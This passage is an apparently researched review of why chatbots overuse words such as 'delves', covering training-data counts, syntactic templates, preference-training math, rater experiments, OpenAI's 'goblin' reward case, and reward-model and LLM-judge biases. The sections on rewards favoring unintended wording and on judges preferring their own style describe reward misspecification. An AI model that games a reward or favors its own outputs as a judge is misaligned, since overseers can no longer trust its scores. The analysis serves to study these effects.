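The OLMo 2 index pools all stages of training, so it is unsuitable for separating pretraining from post-training. Only 1.6 billion of its tokens come from post-training, so even if they contained "delves" at ChatGPT-3.5's rate of 183 opm, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.06 opm. Researchers have to count the post-training data separately, which is easy because there is so little of it. They also have to search for "delves" and "Delves" separately, since the index matches exact tokens.

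Another tool, described in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), can count a given word sequence in a corpus and list the most common ones. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that highlights passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. The program favors long passages with unusual words and keeps about 23 in a typical 458-token answer. It doesn't compare rates, and its developers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's wording. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may never occur as a whole in the data.

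### Sentence patterns learned in pretraining

The best evidence for a pretraining source concerns grammar. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced every word with its part of speech and looked for frequently repeated sequences, which they call templates. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

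One study compared templates from the output of OLMo-7B Instruct with Dolma, the model's pretraining data. The researchers listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a random sample of 10 billion tokens from Dolma. About three quarters of the model's templates were on the list, compared with about a third of the other sequences they checked. The templates also ranked much higher, with a median rank of 337.5, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences.

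The abstract gives the shares as 76% and 35%, with the second figure for human-written text. The results section gives them as 75% and 34%, with the second figure for randomly sampled sequences that are not templates. The description in the results section fits the reported method better, so the study probably doesn't show that the model's patterns are more common in Dolma than the patterns people use.

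The model learned the templates early. At the first checkpoint, after only 4 billion tokens, it already predicted them much better than other sequences, with an average perplexity of about 200 compared with 500. (Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text lower probabilities.) Post-training can't have taught the model patterns it already predicted well before post-training began.

The comparison with random sequences was easy to pass, though. Templates are by definition the patterns a model repeats most, and the most repeated patterns in almost any English text would also be common in Dolma. A fairer test would compare the model's most repeated patterns with those in human writing of the same genre.

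It is also unclear how much OLMo overuses its templates. Among summaries of movie reviews, 97% of OLMo's contained at least one six-word template, compared with 46% of those people wrote. But a longer text has more chances to contain one. Per word, the difference almost disappears:

| Templates per word | People | OLMo-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review summaries | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
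| Medical evidence reviews | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| News summaries | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

Only in the news summaries did OLMo use clearly more templates per word than people did.

### Why finding a pattern does not explain its rate

The frequency explanation requires a pattern to be as common in a model's output as in its pretraining data, but Shaib and colleagues did not compare the two rates. For example, a pattern could occur 100 times per million words in the pretraining data and 1,000 times per million in a model's reviews. It would still be on the list of common patterns, perhaps near the top, even though the model overused it tenfold. "Delve" would easily meet their standard, since Mahapatra found "delve into" about four times per million tokens in a sample of Dolma.

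A model could also learn its sentence patterns in pretraining and the verbs it overuses in post-training. "This study looks at the role" and "This study delves into the role" have the same parts of speech in the same order. If post-training replaced every "looks at" with "delves into", the count of "delves" would rise sharply without changing the count of the pattern.

Not all overused structures come from pretraining, either. *Not X, but When* (2026) follows the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" through the training of five open model families. The construction became more common with fine-tuning in all five, and again with preference training in the two families that had a checkpoint for it, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In the public preference data for those two, preferred answers were 15% and 27% more likely, respectively, than rejected ones to contain it. The study is observational, so it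 can't show that these answers caused the increase.

### From one open model to closed models

Shaib and colleagues then measured templates in eight models without public pretraining data, including GPT-4o. On average, 95% of the models' movie review summaries contained a template, compared with 38% of human texts. They suggest that templates may indicate which sources a model was pretrained on.

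This inference is weak because the paper traced templates to training data in only one model and measured only output for the other eight. A high template rate could come from pretraining, but it could also come from post-training or from the request to write a short summary.

Meta pretrained the three sizes of Llama 2 on the same mix of public data, yet their movie summaries contained 0.047, 0.060 and 0.123 templates per word, from the smallest model to the largest. The data alone can't explain a difference of that size. To identify a model's training sources from its templates, researchers would first have to train otherwise identical models on different corpora and check that each corpus leaves recognizable patterns.

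### Phrases and words followed through training

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) came closest to the full test by counting stock phrases in four public datasets and examining OLMo 2 1B after each stage of training. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
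| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" is about 9,500 times as common in the fine-tuning data as in Dolma. The fine-tuning data contain about 1,740 occurrences, compared with 730 in Dolma, although Dolma is 4,000 times as large. "I don't have time" is less common in both post-training datasets than in Dolma, so not every first-person phrase is more common in the post-training datasets.

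The model changed at the same point. The probability it gave "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" was 0.13% before fine-tuning and 25% afterward. The share of its texts in which it referred to itself as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31%.

Pretraining frequency clearly doesn't explain this kind of phrase. But this is an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone had reason to write "as an AI language model" before chatbots existed, whereas people were already writing "delve". Šekrst also used an earlier version of Dolma as a proxy for OLMo 2's pretraining mix, and did not report how often the model wrote each phrase.

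In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 chatbots asked to pick any word chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts. The rate was 14% after fine-tuning, 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last models would miss the rise to 14% and most of the later fall.

"Serendipity" occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Parikh gives no count for the pretraining data but compared the chatbots' answers with a general word-frequency list. Of the 122 words the chatbots picked, "serendipity" was the 113th most common in human text. Across 96 categories such as trees and tools, the chatbots' most popular answer was the category's most common word in only 14.

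Pretraining still mattered. Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to the chatbots' favorite answers. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened preferences that the base models already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that chatbots' longer answers were already strongly similar after fine-tuning, but it leaves open whether fine-tuning strengthened a similarity already present in the base models.

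Counting words in post-training data can also miss an effect of that training. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that preference training changed which brands Olmo 3 picked, even though the preferred answers in 260,000 preference pairs named the picked brand only three times. The model apparently learned a general taste and applied it to words it had hardly seen in those pairs. "Delve" could likewise become more common without being frequent in the preferred answers.

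### A decisive test with Olmo 3

Researchers could combine these approaches using Olmo 3, whose data and checkpoints are public. For each training stage, they would count how often a word appears in the data and then measure how often the resulting model writes it.

| Stage | Data to count | Model to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages | Last pretraining checkpoint |
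| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, with more math, code and questions | Midtraining checkpoint |
| Long-context training | 50 or 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | Final base model |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers | Fine-tuned model |
| Preference training | Preferred and rejected answers, counted separately | Preference-trained model |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts | Final instruct model |

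Midtraining is a short second phase of base-model training on selected data. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in it, so the final base model has already been trained on text much like a chatbot's. The last pretraining checkpoint is therefore a better starting point than the final base model.

Researchers could do the count on the 150-billion-token sample that Ettinger and colleagues also released, rather than on the full pretraining data. The sample should contain "delves" roughly 24,000 times if the word occurs at 0.21 opm. To test the strict frequency explanation, researchers would also have to count the word in the scientific abstracts within the data. They could then calculate all four factors in the overuse ratio instead of guessing at some of them.

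To measure output, researchers could have every checkpoint continue the first halves of abstracts written before ChatGPT. Because the training data are public, they can leave out any abstract the model saw in training. Using the same openings for every checkpoint also avoids a problem in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). The base models in that study needed worked examples in the prompt, so it treats them only as a reference and not as directly comparable with the later stages.

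When Šekrst removed the markers that set off the user's and the assistant's turns, the share of texts in which the post-trained models referred to themselves as an AI fell from 31–34% to 5–7%. Researchers should therefore test the later checkpoints both with and without these markers, so that they don't mistake an effect of the chat format for a general change in the model's vocabulary.

Collecting 100 uses of a rare word that occurs at 1 opm would take about 100 million words of model output. Running the model over existing abstracts and adding up the probability it assigns to the word at each position takes less computation. The total is the expected number of uses under the model in those contexts, and researchers can compare it directly with the word's actual count in similar training text.

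If Olmo 3's last pretraining checkpoint used "delves" about as often as the abstracts in its data, and the rate then jumped after fine-tuning, the frequency explanation would fail for that model. If the checkpoint and the abstracts both matched the final model's high rate, the explanation would hold. In that case, researchers would still have to check whether human writers or earlier chatbots produced the high rate, because Olmo 3's training data include web pages from as late as December 2024.

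Even a clear jump in the use of "delve" after fine-tuning wouldn't show which examples caused it. To find out, researchers could replace "delve" with a synonym in the example answers and retrain the model from the same checkpoint. This is much more practical than repeating pretraining, since post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the base model.

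### Using open models to check the reference-corpus test

The same counts would show how far to trust reference corpora. Researchers could pretend that Olmo 3's data were hidden, compare its overused words with PubMed, arXiv, news and Wikipedia, and record a verdict for each. They could then look up the real rates. Suppose they did this for 200 words, with these invented results:

| Verdict from reference corpora | Too rare in the real data to explain the overuse | Common enough in the real data |
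|---|---|---|
| Too rare | 120 words | 10 words |
| Common enough | 15 words | 55 words |

Of the 130 words that looked too rare in the reference corpora for frequency to explain their overuse, 120 (92%) were also too rare in the training data. In the table, words looked too rare in 15% of cases (10 of 65) when frequency could explain their overuse, and in 89% (120 of 135) when it could not. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with even odds that frequency could explain a word's overuse would lower that probability to about 15% after finding that the word looked too rare.

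The real error rates for Olmo 3 would apply only partly to closed models. Olmo 3's pretraining data are mostly public text, much like the reference corpora, while a company may add private or licensed material, so the test would probably be more accurate for Olmo 3 than for ChatGPT. Researchers could make the trial more realistic by leaving out any reference corpus that resembles one of Olmo 3's main sources, such as academic papers.

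Open models may also not overuse the words and constructions being studied. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers from the 105 chatbots but only 2% of those from the final Olmo model. In *Not X, but When*, ten of the twelve open checkpoints used the Mandarin construction less than people did, while all five commercial models used it at least 2.5 times as often as people. The first step is therefore to find out which words Olmo 3 overuses, since "delve" may not be one of them.

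## How post-training can make a rare word common

ChatGPT-3.5 writes "delves" hundreds of times as often as biomedical authors do. In theory, preference training can produce a difference that large from a preference so slight that raters would hardly notice it. It is less certain that human raters have such a preference, because Juzek and Ward looked for it twice and found weak, partly contradictory evidence. In the best-documented case of post-training making a rare word common, a reward for a playful personality led OpenAI's models to use "goblin" often.

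### How a slight preference can grow

Developers want preference training to improve a model's scores without changing the model too much. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular training method known as DPO, expresses this goal as maximizing

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

The reward r(x, y) measures how much the judges like answer y to request x. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and a smaller β lets them move further. The best possible new model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it, is

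p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the right-hand side p*. Maximizing the goal is the same as minimizing KL(new model, p*), because the only other term, log Z(x), doesn't depend on the new model. That divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, only when the new model equals p*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

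For two answers A and B to the same request, Z(x) cancels:

p_new(A) ÷ p_new(B) = [p_old(A) ÷ p_old(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

The usual model of preferences sets the difference in reward between two answers equal to the log-odds that a judge prefers the first. In Juzek and Ward's second experiment, raters preferred the abstract with more chatbot-favored words 52.4% of the time, so the difference is ln(52.4 ÷ 47.6) = 0.096. At β = 0.1, the value used in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this difference multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(0.096 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.6. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by 6.8.

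The table also shows how strong a preference would be needed to produce two increases seen earlier. "Underscore" was 29 times as common in Llama's instruct model as in its base model, and "delves" was about 870 times as common in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts as in PubMed in 2020.

| β | Effect of a 52.4% preference on the odds | Preference needed for a factor of 29 | Preference needed for a factor of 870 |
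|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 2.6 | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| 0.05 | × 6.8 | 54.2% | 58.4% |
| 0.01 | × 15,000 | 50.8% | 51.7% |

The result depends strongly on β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports pilot tests of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, in which 0.01 worked best. At that value the formula gives a factor of 15,000, but it assumes that training continues until nothing more can be gained. Developers stop well before that, so the factor is not a realistic forecast. Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training improved performance up to a point and then reduced it.

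Values of β from different recipes aren't always comparable either. Ettinger and colleagues set β to 5 for Olmo 3, but their version of the formula divides β by the length of the answer. For a 200-token answer, the effective β is 0.025, a much looser limit than 5 suggests, and a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds by about 47.

This simplified calculation applies to whole answers, not single words. The preferred abstracts contained several favored words, and if five of them contributed equally, each would account for a factor of only 1.2 at β = 0.1. Juzek and Ward also chose pairs that differed as much as possible, so raters would probably have a weaker preference between two ordinary answers.

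The formula helps explain why the largest ratios belong to rare words. Suppose a preference multiplies by 6.8 the odds that an answer contains a certain word. If one answer in 1,000 contained the word before training, almost seven in 1,000 will contain it afterward. If half of the answers contained it before training, the share will rise only to 87%, which is less than double.

The formula can't raise a probability of zero, however large the reward. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) gives the example of "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they check a step. When the base model lacked this use of the word, reinforcement learning did not introduce it, even though the model's accuracy rose. Midtraining or training on examples of reasoning introduced the habit, and reinforcement learning then changed how often the model used it. Pretraining therefore has to give a word a probability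 above zero, but a very low frequency may be enough.

### Whether raters prefer these words

In their first experiment, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of short PubMed abstracts, one with at least three focal words and one with none. They recruited 201 participants in India to choose the version they preferred, and kept 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants slightly favored the versions without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174).

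In half of the pairs, the version with focal words had "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the alternative in these pairs about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). They had no clear preference in the other pairs (p = 0.651).

The experiment was too small to find a slight preference. It would take about 3,400 ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 52.4%. The method also put the focal words at a disadvantage, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge. ChatGPT had to use words such as "surpasses" even when they didn't fit the study, which made the abstracts worse.

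Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to be wary of "delve". The people who rated OpenAI's early chatbots couldn't have known it as a chatbot word, so they may have reacted to it differently. This makes the result poor evidence about what those raters liked in 2022.

To avoid forcing words into the text in the second experiment, Juzek and Ward had Llama's instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how much post-training had increased the frequency of its words, and selected 30 pairs that were similar in length but very different in score. To imitate the workforce that AI companies often hire, they recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia.

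Excluding almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test gave p < 0.01, but it assumes that the ratings are independent, and each participant rated up to 20 pairs.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report a highly significant result (z = 33.20), but it tests whether the share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The standard error implied by these figures is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split (p ≈ 0.13). The true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55.5%, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to multiplying the odds by between 0.8 and 9.

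If raters' taste caused the increases, raters should have liked "nuanced", which had the largest percentage increase of any word in Llama's post-training. But when the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. At β = 0.1, a 46.6% preference would cut the odds of answers containing the word to about a quarter, yet Llama's instruct model used it far more than its base model did.

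Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have noticed "nuanced" and disliked it for the same reason as "delve". That is possible, but they had not planned to examine the word and thought of the explanation after seeing the result. The explanation also makes the theory hard to disprove, since a preference for a word counts as support and a dislike can mean that participants recognized it. Juzek and Ward say that more data is needed. One test would be to ask participants afterward which words they associate with chatbots, and see whether only those who named "nuanced" avoided it.

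The score may also have given "nuanced" far too much weight. Each use of the word added 8.3 points to a version's score, more than the average difference of 5.5 points between the two versions, even though the word's huge percentage increase is based on about one use by the base model.

The second experiment provides no evidence about "delve". Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained any of the 21 focal words, because many people already knew these words as signs of AI writing. Their only direct evidence of how raters react to "delve" comes from the first experiment, where raters disliked it.

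It is also unclear why raters would favor such words. Juzek and Ward suggest that underpaid workers in a hurry may treat an elaborate word as a sign of quality, because spotting it is quicker than judging the content. Age, region or dialect could also matter, and neither experiment separates these causes. If haste is the reason, excluding inattentive participants may have removed the people most like these workers.

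Boggia extends the theory beyond words and thinks preference training is probably the decisive cause of constructions like "not a job but a calling", because raters tend to reward confident phrasing. Boggia acknowledges that this is an inference from Juzek and Ward's work on vocabulary, and that measurements of finished models can't settle it.

### How OpenAI traced "goblin"

Using internal records that outside researchers lack, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff paid little attention to the increase until GPT-5.4, when both words became much more common.

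The first clue was that "goblin" occurred mostly under ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of the word. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly.

This clue alone could not rule out pretraining as the cause. A request to be nerdy may lead the model to use fantasy vocabulary it learned from human writing, just as other changes in context affect its word choice. OpenAI therefore took answers the model gave during reinforcement learning and compared those that used creature words with those that didn't, on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

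During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present. According to OpenAI, answers containing the words were then reused in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Staff later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the retirement. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

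The case shows that a reward can make a rare word common without anyone intending it, though it leaves unclear how much each step contributed. OpenAI gives the share of datasets in which the reward favored creature words, but not how strongly. It also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the overuse of "goblin" stopped.

Outsiders could have discovered part of this. They could have measured the increase by sending the same requests to successive versions, and found the concentration in Nerdy answers by switching personalities. A jump between releases would have given them good reason to suspect post-training.

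Outsiders could not have identified the reward, the answers it favored or the examples in the fine-tuning data. With GPT-5.5 they would have had even less evidence, because the setting that started the habit no longer existed. They might well have guessed that human raters liked goblins, when the cause was the reward for a playful style. Similarly, the evidence about "delve" suggests that post-training was responsible but does not show which part.

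### How models pass on words through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually has the same mathematical goal as pretraining, so it pushes a model toward the word frequencies of the example answers. For Llama 3, Meta calculated the loss on the answers but not on the users' requests.

A model can also write the examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes fine-tuning on synthetic data and on "rejection-sampled" answers, for which a developer generates several answers to a request and keeps the best. If ChatGPT-3.5 wrote 10% of a set of example abstracts and biomedical authors wrote the rest, "delves" would be almost 90 times as common in the set as in human abstracts.

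A fairly small amount of such data may be enough to change a model's habits. In an Italian test, Boggia trained a small set of added weights on example answers and almost eliminated the "not X but Y" construction. This shows that fine-tuning can easily change how often a model uses a construction, although in this case it made the construction rarer.

Copying can spread an overused word between companies' models, as Milička and colleagues suggest for "testament to", but it doesn't explain why the first model overused it. An explanation needs something that favors the word each time a developer selects answers. Suppose a developer generates two answers to every request, keeps the one that judges prefer, and trains the next model on the result. If judges prefer an answer with a rare word over one without it 52.4% of the time, the word's rate rises by only about 5% per round, and a tenfold increase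 takes 49 rounds.

A consistent automatic judge can make a word common much faster. If it chooses from eight candidate answers and always picks one with the word when available, the word can become almost eight times as common in each round while it is still rare. Three rounds could make it about 500 times as common.

Real automatic judges are not that consistent, but they can exaggerate human preferences. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models on several features of style and found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. It traced their biases to slight patterns in the training data, which the models magnified. A preference too weak to matter in human ratings could therefore matter once a reward model has learned it.

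### Judges that prefer familiar wording

Pretraining frequency could also act indirectly if judges prefer wording that is common in ordinary text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. The raters did favor text to which a base model gave a higher probability. To describe this, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts (plus an error term):

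r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log p_old(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for preference training gives

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so among equally good answers, probability shifts toward those that were already more likely, as it does at a low temperature. At α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, an extreme effect. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If their estimate refers to an average over tokens, the equivalent α for a 200-token answer is only about 0.003, and the exponent is 1.03.

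Whatever its size, this bias toward typical text generally makes "delves" less likely. If a base model gives "examines" a higher probability than "delves" at some point in a sentence, the bias widens the gap. It could make "delves" more likely only where "delves" is already the more probable word, perhaps in a stock opening. It is a better explanation for phrases such as "these results suggest", which people also write often.

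The same paper gives an example of how a chatbot can retain word frequencies from pretraining without using words at those rates. Asked to name a US state, the model answered "California" 95% of the time. When the researchers instead asked for states with their probabilities, the averaged probabilities were close to how often the names appear in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus.

Reward models also tend to favor common words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models every token in their vocabularies as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More frequent words scored significantly higher in seven to ten of the models, depending on the question. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the pattern remained in two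 to eight models. They suggest that it comes from the base model, the existing language model that developers train further to make a reward model.

A reward model can strongly favor a rare word despite a general bias toward common ones. One reward model scored "felicity" above "love" in lowercase, and "sonder", a word coined in 2012, above "wonder". However, these were one-word answers to big questions, which are very different from scientific abstracts.

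Pretraining can shape a reward model's preferences in other ways. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built from Llama and Gemma. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities.

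They then trained new reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model on identical preference data. The gap narrowed at first but remained after 77,000 comparisons, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more. A base model could therefore pass a preference for certain words to the reward model, which would then reward a chatbot for using them. Pretraining would then be a cause of the overuse, but this wouldn't support the frequency explanation, because the chatbot could end up using the words far more often than they appear in the pretraining text. The study also doesn't establish that the base models' preferences came from word counts.

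A chatbot used to judge answers may reward habits that chatbots already have. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the judgments of six open models with those of people. Four of the models favored predictable text more strongly than people did, and for most of the models it made little difference whether they had written the text themselves. Once "emphasize" has become typical of a model's writing, a judge built from that model may prefer answers that contain the word.

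This could start a cycle in which each round of training makes the writing more predictable and strengthens the judge's preference for predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for such a cycle in two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. After post-training, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured by a model from the other family. Nearly all of the change came with fine-tuning on example answers. But the judges' preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point, and the data make growth of more than about five points unlikely.

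The test used only ten story prompts and models with 7 billion parameters, so larger judges may behave differently. It measured whether the preference grew, but a judge with a small, constant preference for familiar wording could still reinforce a habit in every round. Such a judge would help keep an overused word common, but something else would first have to make the word familiar.
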